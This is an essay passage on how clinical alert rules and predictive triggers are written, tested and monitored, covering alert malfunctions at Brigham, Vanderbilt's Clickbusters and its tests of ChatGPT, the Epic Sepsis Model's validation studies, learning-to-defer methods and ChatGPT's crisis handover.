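In all four Brigham cases, the hazard was real and the threshold was reasonable. The failures were in the other three jobs of authorship: connecting the rule to patient data, testing it and revising it. A thyroid specialist who read the amiodarone rule at any time between 2009 and 2013 would have approved it, because the number 40 would have meant nothing to them. Medical expertise therefore didn't protect these rules, and neither did having engineers, since an engineer probably broke the lead reminder.

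The 68 cases don't show that engineering is the weak point of most rules. Wright and colleagues define a malfunction as an alert that doesn't work as its designers intended or expected. This excludes pointless drug-interaction warnings that fire exactly as designed, which doctors see far more often. Some of the 68 cases were also clinical mistakes. In one, an expert writing a rule for all forms of the blood thinner heparin listed the codes for the ordinary form and left out the low-molecular-weight ones.

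### Watching how often an alert fires

After the Brigham failures, Wright and colleagues recommended testing both old and new rules in the live system after any change to the rules and after major upgrades. They also recommended that someone other than the person who built the rule do the testing. Several organisations in the later collection banned testing in the live system, which left them no good way to check that a rule still worked there. The choice of test patient also matters, because the broken reminder would have passed a test on a patient whose amiodarone order dated from before November 2009 and so still had code 40.

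Hospitals can also track how often each alert fires. Suppose an alert normally fires 100 times a week. If the firings are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. A common rule in industrial quality control is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the average, which here means below 70 or above 130. An alert that suddenly stops firing will fail this check in the first week.

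A slow decline like the amiodarone alert's takes longer to detect. Suppose the weekly counts are 99, 95, 97, 91, 93, 88, 90 and 85. None is near 70, but all eight are below the average, and a second common check flags eight in a row on the same side of the average. The average has to come from a period when the alert was known to work. If the software keeps recalculating it from recent weeks, the average will fall along with the counts.

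These checks also raise false alarms. A healthy alert has a 1 in 128 chance that its last eight counts all fall on the same side of the average, so a hospital with 200 alerts should expect one or two false flags at any time from this check alone. Kassakian and colleagues' results were noisier. They could use such checks on only 154 of the 226 alerts, because the others lacked a steady enough history. The checks flagged 62 alerts, including 18 of the 19 that an expert reading the graphs had found suspicious. But the whole study confirmed only four malfunctions, so most of the flags would not have led staff to one.

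More elaborate statistics may help. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison in which six methods all found the known malfunctions in four systems, but faults that researchers already know about are easier to find than new ones. No method that looks for changes will catch a rule that was wrong from its first day, as more than half of those in the larger collection were.

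Prevention also costs money. *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts and reminders* (Wright, Ash and colleagues, 2018) describes how a panel of 28 experts, 25 of whom stayed for the second round, narrowed 72 possible precautions to 47. These cover areas including design, building, testing, monitoring and governance. The panel accepted that not every hospital could manage all of them. The most robust ones require a data warehouse, a separate database for analysing records. The experts also asked how hospitals and vendors should share the responsibility.

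Newer evidence suggests that monitoring still needs people who understand the medicine. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in one alert about blood pressure in kidney patients at the hospital group that includes Brigham. Most came from mistakes in designing or building the alert, and the team traced the causes mainly from clinicians' feedback and patients' charts.

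Feedback depends on what clinicians will tolerate, though. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham, one of whom said that false positives are tolerable "for things that are more serious". That is reasonable, but a clinician who expects false alarms from an alert may not think to report it when it breaks.

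In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system. One of them warns staff when a patient's isolation precautions don't match the infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, but technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. A graph of the surge couldn't show its cause, and Mayo's panel of more than 30 experts wasn't familiar with the alert, so the team interviewed staff at the site with the most overrides. The team also recommended who should own each alert among the clinicians who use it. An owner in infection control would probably have known that the masking policy was about to change.

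## Hospital alerts revised by clinicians and by a language model

In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville recruited clinicians to review its alerts by making the work a competition called Clickbusters. VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022) calls it a grassroots programme, which the hospital's informatics centre organised with the IT department.

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that Vanderbilt had 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted only 9.1% of the alerts that interrupted them and 1.5% of all alerts.

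### A competition to fix alerts

Most participants were "physician builders", staff whom the hospital had trained and certified to customise its record system. Despite the name, these include nurses, pharmacists and therapists. Anyone else with an interest could also join, and five of the 24 participants had no certification. Each participant picked an alert, often one that fired a lot in their own specialty, and worked through ten steps:

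1. Read the alert's logic.
2. Look up how often it fires and how often people accept it.
3. Find out who built it and why.
4. Read a sample of dismissed alerts, and write to the people who get the most of them.
5. Check the medical evidence.
6. Decide whether the alert should exist and what to change.
7. Discuss the change with the clinical and technical staff concerned.
8. Make the change in a development copy of the system.
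9. Test and release it.
10. Measure the effect and share the results.

Most of the builders hadn't used the alert tools since their training, so the organisers made a video for each step. Participants earned up to 15 points per alert, multiplied by a score for how complex the alert was and how much it burdened staff. The winners got a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards worth up to $250. Some participants spent two hours in total and others 20 or more.

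Over two rounds of about three months each, participants reviewed 84 alerts. They left 32 unchanged, changed 42 and switched off 10. Weekly firings fell by 71,227, or about 15%, after adjusting for changes in how often untouched alerts fired. More than half of the drop came from switching off one chronic care alert, which accounted for 40,813 firings a week. Everything else together cut firings by about 6%.

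Nobody appears to have measured missed hazards afterwards. In step 10, participants are supposed to monitor related measures of care quality, but McCoy and colleagues report only how often alerts fired. If staff had accepted the removed alerts at the average rate of 1.5%, about 1,070 a week would have led somebody to act. The true number is probably lower, since participants were looking for useless alerts, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm that.

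The scoring also favoured work on noisy alerts, because it calculated burden from firings and overrides. A separate prize rewarded removing the most clicks. An alert that had stopped working unnoticed, like the amiodarone reminder in Boston, would have had a low burden score and attracted little interest.

### What clinicians and builders each contributed

A participant who was a primary care physician without builder certification got the chronic care alert removed, and the informatics staff made the change. Switching off an alert isn't hard, but somebody had to recognise that 40,000 firings a week were unnecessary, and the people who maintained the system had apparently left it running.

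Clinicians also knew how a warning fits into a working day. One of the prize-winning changes replaced an alert about high blood pressure in children with an indicator next to the blood pressure reading in the patient's chart, which could give the same medical information without interrupting the clinician.

Specialist knowledge isn't enough for this, though. McCoy and colleagues recommend pairing a breast surgeon's or radiologist's advice on a breast cancer screening alert with the views of primary care doctors, who usually order the screening and know when the alert gets in the way.

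Participants needed the build team to provide data on when alerts fired, explain each alert's history and help release changes. Those who weren't builders also needed someone to edit the alerts for them. Their changes still went through the existing review process and were usually approved quickly.

### ChatGPT's suggestions

In *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, Wright and colleagues (2023) later tested ChatGPT on seven of the Clickbusters alerts. They gave it a description of each alert and its current criteria, then asked what exclusions to add, meaning conditions under which the alert should not appear. For some alerts, they also asked which drugs or diagnoses were missing from a list.

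The researchers mixed 36 suggestions from ChatGPT with 29 that four physicians and a pharmacist had made during Clickbusters. Five experts then rated all 65 from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), without knowing who or what had written each one.

| Statement | ChatGPT, average | People, average |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for improving the alert | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Acceptable without edits | 1.8 | 2.8 |
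| Redundant with the existing logic (lower is better) | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Nine of the 20 top-rated suggestions came from ChatGPT. A quarter of its suggestions made the top 20, compared with 38% of those written by people. Despite the blinding, raters may have been able to tell which suggestions were ChatGPT's, because they were more than twice as long on average.

Six of those nine concerned one alert, which warns against giving live-virus vaccines to patients with weak immune systems. Improving it mostly means listing more drugs and treatments that suppress immunity. A language model can produce this sort of list in seconds, whereas the pathologist in Sydney would have struggled to write one from memory. But ChatGPT's list included "etanerfigut", a drug that doesn't exist.

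The best human suggestions relied on knowledge of the hospital. The top-rated suggestion overall was to show an alert about nausea after surgery to fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. In another, a clinician pointed out that this alert checked for past nausea in the patient's problem list but not in the last anaesthetic assessment. ChatGPT could not have known either fact from the criteria it received.

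Three of ChatGPT's top-rated suggestions for the vaccine alert were to "exclude" patients with weakened immunity, such as those on chemotherapy. Taken literally, this would turn off the alert for the patients it is supposed to protect. The experts rated these suggestions as useful, presumably because they understood them to mean excluding the patients from the vaccine. An engineer who implemented the exclusion as written could have caused the alert to miss a serious hazard.

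Only two of the 36 suggestions scored 3 or more for being acceptable without edits. One was to silence a warning about a missing INR test for patients on warfarin if the test was already pending. The experts liked some of the others but noted that somebody would first have to find the right codes in the record system.

This early result came from a model based on GPT-3.5 that had no access to medical databases or the hospital's records. It still supports a modest role for such models as a source of ideas. In Vanderbilt Health's *Chatbot Weighs In for Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Liu argued that human reviewers may understand how an alert works in their own job but ignore its effect on other professions.

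A later test with GPT-4 went better. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) had it summarise 3,919 comments that clinicians typed when dismissing eight alerts. Two physicians summarised the same comments, and five experts rated the results blind. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the physicians', and accuracy scores were about the same. Vanderbilt's clinicians write nearly 86,000 such comments a year, so people may read most of them only in summary.

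### Exclusions mined from overrides

Software can also use records of dismissed alerts to look for situations where an alert should not appear. In *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) trained models on almost three million alert firings at Vanderbilt from 2019 and 2020. The models used 2,689 facts about the patient, the user and the situation to predict whether the user would accept an alert. Other software then turned the patterns into readable rules. For example, staff on the postnatal ward rarely accepted a warning against anti-inflammatory painkillers in pregnancy, which suggests that the warning should not appear there.

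This produced 1,727 candidate exclusions. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes that the hospital had already made, and clinicians judged another 20 to be right. These 96 exclusions would have removed 9.3% of all alert firings. As with Clickbusters, most of the reduction came from a few very noisy alerts. Two alerts accounted for 92% of it, one about marking patients as having arrived in their beds and one about reviewing the medicines they take at home.

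The clinicians' reactions are more informative than the totals:

| Alert | Proposed exclusion | Clinicians' response |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic advice on a patient's first warfarin dose | Visits to the anticoagulation clinic | Right, because almost none of these patients are new to warfarin |
| Offer naloxone, an overdose antidote, with opioids | Prescription refills | Mixed opinions; the hospital kept the alert because of state law |
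| Patient reports suicidal thoughts | Staff logged in under a psychiatric consultation department | Wrong, because the login department has no bearing on the patient's safety |

The first and last cases looked the same in the data, since in both a group of staff kept dismissing an alert. Clinicians had to explain that one group had a good reason and the other might need retraining.

### Annoyed staff and harmed patients

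The suicide alert illustrates a basic objection to this approach, that overrides reflect staff annoyance rather than harm to patients. Doctors were often wrong to dismiss kidney alerts, for example, so software that learned from those overrides would recommend silencing alerts that doctors should have followed.

*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this problem "suppression bias". Suppose an AI system correctly recommends a heart failure drug, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors reject the advice because they don't feel confident starting the drug themselves. A system that counts each rejection as evidence against the advice will stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues, who work for a company called Altitude, propose sorting overrides by cause and linking them to what later happens to the patient. The idea is sensible, but they have not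 yet published a validation of it.

The best reply to the objection is that an override can show which alert to review without settling whether or how to change it. Vanderbilt's clinicians rejected the exclusion for the suicide alert, so the safeguard worked in that case. Overrides can also expose faults. When an emergency department alert recommended insulin, clinicians kept dismissing it and leaving comments like "patient is already on insulin". Researchers traced this to an error that made the alert miss some earlier doses.

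This reply is convincing as long as somebody with the right knowledge checks each proposal, but it doesn't establish that the approved exclusions are safe. A mined exclusion qualified only if staff had ignored more than 98% of the firings it covered. Staff may therefore have acted on up to about 5,600 of the 278,807 firings that the 96 exclusions would have removed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on patients is unknown.

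A hospital could check whether silencing an alert harms patients by keeping the alert running in the background, hidden from clinicians, and reading the charts of patients it would have flagged. But if reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cases and find no harm, they can be 95% confident only that the rate of harm is below about 1%. For an alert like the chronic care one, 1% is about 400 firings a week.

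Even this wouldn't help with hazards for which no alert exists. Finding those takes another source, such as medical guidelines.

### Rules drafted by newer models

Several groups have tried using language models to write whole sets of rules. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for rules to sort COVID-19 patients by risk. They compared the models' rules with a set that senior clinicians in Melbourne had written and two hospitals had used. The system sorted patients into red, amber and green, with "uncertain" for those with incomplete data.

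When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to choose for themselves what to measure, their usable rule sets agreed with the clinicians' rules on at most 26% of assessments. Agreement was much higher when models were told which variables the clinicians used, averaging from 31.6% to 81.7% depending on the model and the style of prompt. Grok-4 did best. But the results were erratic. With one style of prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement ranged from 2% to 85% over ten attempts. These figures measure agreement with the clinicians' rules, so a model could score lower for making a better decision, but such a wide range is still hard to justify. Newer models may well be more consistent.

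Translating an existing guideline is easier than inventing rules because the medical decisions have already been made. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, had Claude Opus 4.5 convert British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules that a computer can run. Three clinicians checked every rule against the original text. The model rarely invented content, but only about 55% of its translations of the lung guideline were fully correct. Its usual mistake was to omit a detail. If it left out the word "urgent", for example, a doctor would see a recommendation for a scan but not that the patient shouldn't wait.

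On 20 pancreatic cancer cases written by oncologists, the rules produced about 77% of the recommendations they should have, and 89% of those they produced were correct. Most of the errors came from extracting the patient's details from the text, so the problem was again in connecting the rules to the data. Gupta and colleagues consider expert review necessary and don't think the system is ready for clinical use.

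*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a system that turns each recommendation into a decision tree and then into a short program, and automatically tests whether the program runs and matches the tree. These tests would catch programming mistakes, but if the tree left out the word "urgent" from the recommendation, they would miss the error because the program would still match the tree.

### Dividing up the work

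Together, these studies suggest that models and data analysis should propose changes, clinicians should judge them, and engineers should implement them. This seems about right for existing alerts, but it makes clinicians' time the bottleneck, since proposals now take little effort to generate and clinicians have no more time to review them. At Vanderbilt, 96 of the 1,727 mined candidates, or one in 18, were confirmed as improvements. The software could filter out some of the rest, which concerned alerts the hospital had since retired, but a clinician who has just rejected a dozen bad ideas may read the next one less carefully.

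Judging is also harder to separate from implementing than it sounds. The Melbourne study found that models' rules failed to mark incomplete data as "uncertain". In the cancer study, the software treated any fact missing from the record as false, so if nobody had recorded whether a patient had jaundice, the rules assumed the patient didn't have it. Matthews, in Cycorp's report, wanted experts to make this kind of choice beforehand, though an engineer might regard it as a technical default. A clinician should also test a finished stop rule on a patient whose record is incomplete.

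## A sepsis warning model whose vendor built the trigger

Hundreds of American hospitals rely on a statistical model to warn of sepsis. The record-system vendor Epic trained it on past patients. Clinicians can read a written rule and object to it, whoever drafted it, but this model is harder to read.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection, in which the patient's organs begin to fail. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast pulse are also common in patients who don't have sepsis, so a trigger that fired a few hours before doctors noticed the condition would be very useful.

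### From records to a score

Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The training program gave a weight to each fact it used from the record, such as a vital sign, a laboratory result or a drug order, choosing the weights that best separated past patients with sepsis from the rest. To score a new patient, the software adds up the weights that apply and converts the total to a number from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and sends an alert once the score reaches a threshold.

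Epic chose the model's training data, the definition of sepsis and the information the model could use. The operations committee at the University of Michigan's hospital set the threshold at 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

A physician can say from experience whether one new bruise is enough to hold up a prescription, but nobody has learned that way what a patient with a score of 6 looks like. To find out whether 6 is a good threshold, a hospital has to run the model on its own patients and count the mistakes.

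### The count at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by researchers at the university in 2021, gave such a count. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

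Epic's own figures were much better. It reported an AUC (the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it) of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. A coin toss would get 0.5. Epic had also reported a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%, according to CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019). These values can't be strictly compared with Michigan's 12%, because positive predictive value depends on how common sepsis is.

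Doctors had already spotted most of the 843 patients the model caught, and only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics promptly. The model flagged 38 patients for each one whose treatment an alert could have sped up.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the configuration hypothetical and said the threshold was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses. It also said that each health system needs to set its own thresholds, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

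The last point is fair, since finding 183 such patients could justify many unnecessary checks. The complaint about the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's suggested range and changing it would not have fixed the model's poor ranking of patients. The model already missed two-thirds of cases at 6, and a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more.

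Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the problem to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the training data, Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised them. It also used antibiotic orders as an input.

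Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
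| Only those before doctors ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors began to act, Epic's model did no better than chance. Some of this drop is to be expected, because early scores rely on less data. The performance of a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but that of Epic's model fell further.

This mistake was in naming the hazard, the first of the five jobs in writing a stop rule. Anyone who wrote out "warn the doctor about sepsis if the doctor has ordered antibiotics" would probably have noticed the problem, but in the trained model the same idea was spread over a billing definition and a list of weights.

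In the model's favour, one before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the introduction of an alert based on it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) warn in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this study also relied on billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

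### A better model with the same false alarms

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses a standard clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and lets each hospital retrain it on local patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

These figures come from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, who tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version was better everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases at each:

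| Health system | Threshold needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could get a very different result, even though all four sites had retrained the model on their own patients. At Michigan, that threshold would catch well under 60% of cases. Epic can't choose one threshold that works well for every hospital, so it was right in 2021 that hospitals have to set their own. But a hospital can only do this sensibly if it has people who can run such a test, and Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals adopt sepsis tools without one.

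The 60% sensitivity at Michigan also leaves out some patients. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity to about 42%, although no trigger could have given much warning for patients who were already so ill on arrival.

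Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new version at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. Epic supplied the design and the list of inputs, the hospital's staff matched the inputs to their own records, and the model was trained on about 250,000 local encounters. Scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics were about as accurate as the others, so Epic seems to have fixed the worst fault of the first version. But accuracy fell from an AUC of 0.89 to 0.75 for scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

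False alarms were still common at the threshold with the best statistical balance, 9, which caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Only 11% of those flagged had sepsis. Choosing that balance is also a value judgement, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. About 33 patients didn't have sepsis for each one who did, so equal weighting treats a missed case as about 33 times as bad as a false alarm. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18.

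Even the number of hazards depends on the medical choice of how to define sepsis. The same 198,494 encounters included 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 2,366 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting. At a threshold of 9, 11% of the encounters the model flagged were true alarms under Sepsis-3. Under the quality-reporting definition, fewer than 6% of the same flagged encounters would have been true alarms, even if the model had caught every case.

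The rate of false alerts also depends on how researchers count them. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 stays at three other hospitals in the Boston area. They used Epic's general version without retraining, at the threshold of 25 that the company recommends for a first evaluation. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, they found 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24, which is closer to what a nurse experiences.

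Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for a while after the first. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, because an early false alarm can silence a later correct alert. Their method may overstate the harm, since a nurse who checks a patient after the early alert might watch them more closely for the rest of the shift. But the length of the silence is part of the stop rule, and the hospital, not Epic, usually sets it.

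### What the pandemic did to an unchanged trigger

In spring 2020 the first version was still running with its original weights when hospitals filled up with a disease that hadn't existed in its training data. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, applied a threshold of 6 throughout and compared the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case:

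| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains some of the increase in the share of patients who triggered alerts, but not the rise in total alerts, because the absence of healthier patients doesn't create new ones.

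After nurses at Michigan complained, the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Singh chaired the committee that made the decision. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever had been decent evidence of a bacterial infection, but now it often meant a virus, which antibiotics don't treat.

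Turning off a sepsis alarm during a pandemic is drastic, and nobody knows how many of the alerts were false, because the study of the 24 hospitals didn't measure accuracy. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well with and without COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. If so, the model's ranking of patients still worked and only the alert threshold was wrong. A higher threshold might then have been enough, but the hospital would have had to choose it within weeks, with few finished cases to test it on. Michigan later resumed using the model, and relied on the first version for alerts until it adopted the second in November 2024.

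Nurses noticed this drift within weeks because it produced more alerts, whereas the amiodarone reminder in Boston faded unnoticed for over three years. That doesn't make learned triggers safer, because a drift toward fewer alerts could be even harder to spot than a broken rule. If a laboratory renames a test, a written rule may stop firing, but a model with dozens of inputs might treat the result as missing and score everyone two points lower. Patients who would have scored 7 would then score 5 and get no alert. The system would still appear to work because the sickest patients would continue to trigger alerts.

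Finlayson and colleagues list many less dramatic causes of drift, including new laboratory methods, hospital mergers and changes in how insurers pay. Higher payments for sepsis, for example, have led hospitals to record it more often.

A successful model can also make its own future training data misleading. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports on a simulation, based on intensive care records, in which using predictive models could make them and other models less accurate. For example, an alert may lead to early treatment, and the patient never develops the disease. The record then shows a high score followed by a good outcome, and a model retrained on such records may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

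### Triggers that a program learns

Epic's model still has a human-chosen threshold. In a method called learning to defer, a program learns when to hand over as well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from samples of an expert's decisions. Training tries to minimise the errors of the human and the system together:

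total error = average of (1 − r) × S + r × H

Here r is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. S is 1 if the system's answer is wrong, H is 1 if the human's answer is wrong, and each is otherwise 0. The best policy is to hand over every case that the human is less likely than the system to get wrong.

In this invented example, a system and a radiologist read three chest X-rays:

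| X-ray | System's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 2% | 4% | System |
| Faint rib fracture | 20% | 8% | Radiologist |
| Badly blurred image | 40% | 45% | System |

The average error is 21% for the system alone, 19% for the radiologist alone and 17% for the two together. But the system keeps the blurred image, on which it has a 40% chance of being wrong, because the radiologist would do slightly worse. A doctor writing a stop rule would almost certainly want the system to stop there, and might want another X-ray taken, but the formula doesn't include that option.

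It also treats a missed cancer and a needless follow-up as equally bad, and leaves out the radiologist's time. Developers can add penalties for these, but somebody has to choose how large they are, so people still shape the trigger even though nobody writes its conditions.

Learning to defer has had little testing with real doctors. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe their study, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, as the first to use real radiologists' readings of medical images rather than simulated ones. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read for 14 conditions, with and without an AI system's suggestions. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with suggestions 92.3%. Standard learning to defer scored 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

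Sun and colleagues then added a third option, handing the case to a radiologist along with the AI's suggestion. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The gain is large, but it comes from a small dataset and the best of many configurations. They also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because different people had read different images.

The best configuration did just as well when its trigger received the name of the condition but not the image. In effect, it had learned a list of 14 conditions and the best way to handle each, which a radiologist could check in a few minutes.

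Learning to defer needs records of both the human's decision and the right answer. Sun and colleagues found only one suitable public dataset. The method also needs the human's performance to stay constant, but people's performance varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper proposes a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and hands over less when performance drops. The system beat the standard method in tests with simulated experts. In a hospital, though, the right answer to a scan may take weeks to emerge, which is too late to track a radiologist's performance during a shift. The policy is also a bit odd as a safety measure, because it gives the machine more to decide alone when a simpler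 response would be to let the radiologist take a break.

The model also has to stay the same. If a vendor replaces it, the system will compare the radiologist with a model that is no longer in use.

### Learned rules that oncologists could read

A program can also learn if-then rules, which doctors can then correct. Trojan, Laurenzi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, tried this with 214 patients who recorded their symptoms in a smartphone app during treatment. Forty of them made a total of 54 unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital. The researchers aimed to warn of these visits up to three days ahead.

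The researchers first asked an expert to write the rules. The expert named seven combinations of symptoms, such as fever, fatigue, joint pain and cough together, and the researchers set the severity thresholds. These rules caught none of the visits, but the expert worked alone and without seeing any data, and some of the rules were very strict. The first rule required four symptoms at once, though patients reported only slightly more than three a day on average.

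A rule-learning program did better, but still performed poorly. When the researchers weighted a miss the same as a false alarm, it produced no rules, because never raising an alarm gave the lowest penalty. They then weighted a miss ten times as heavily. On patients outside its training data, the program caught 6 of the 32 diary entries that should have triggered a warning (19%) and raised 122 false alarms, so about 5% of its warnings were right. Under that weighting, its penalty was 382 points, compared with 320 for never raising an alarm. The rules would be worth using only if a miss were more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

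Two oncologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then reviewed seven rules that the program had learned from the full dataset. They considered six reasonable and useful. They rejected the seventh, which was about abdominal pain in patients whose cancer had spread, because the pain could have an ordinary cause such as constipation. They mainly complained that some rules were too general. One rule raised a warning for a slight fever and somewhat reduced wellbeing, which the oncologists thought would probably have passed without treatment. They suggested a blood test for infection before any warning. They wanted another rule to also require nausea, fatigue or pain.

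The oncologists also decided what should happen when a rule fired, which the program couldn't learn from so few visits. For patients on one chemotherapy drug who had lost their appetite and felt unwell, they suggested more help with side effects instead of an automatic trip to hospital. The researchers could test only one proposed change on the existing data, which was to add a condition to a rule. The rule's warnings were then right more often, but it caught fewer of the visits.

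## ChatGPT and Google's AMIE: when a health chatbot hands over to people

A health chatbot has few written rules that an expert could correct the way the oncologists corrected the learned cancer rules. Its developer trains it on examples of good and bad answers, many from clinicians, and the model then determines in each conversation whether to send the user to a human.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has a fairly weak handover. It can tell someone to go to an emergency department or show them a crisis line, but no doctor hears about the case unless the user acts. When Google tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, at a Boston clinic, a physician watched every conversation.

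### What clinicians contributed to ChatGPT

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them supported the company's mental health work over a few months. They wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, analysed and rated the model's answers, and gave general advice.

OpenAI wrote the criteria itself, in detailed guides that describe the warning signs in a conversation and how the model should respond. Outside experts then reviewed its definitions and policies. The company used the guides to train the model and to score it. So clinicians helped identify the hazards and judge the test results, but the model had to learn from examples how worrying a message must be before it suggests a crisis line.

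When the clinicians rated answers as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had tossed coins.

OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its guides than the August version of GPT-5. This estimate measures how closely the model follows the guides, so it can't detect a hazard that the guides leave out. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. On an automated test of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that followed the guides rose from 77% to 91%.

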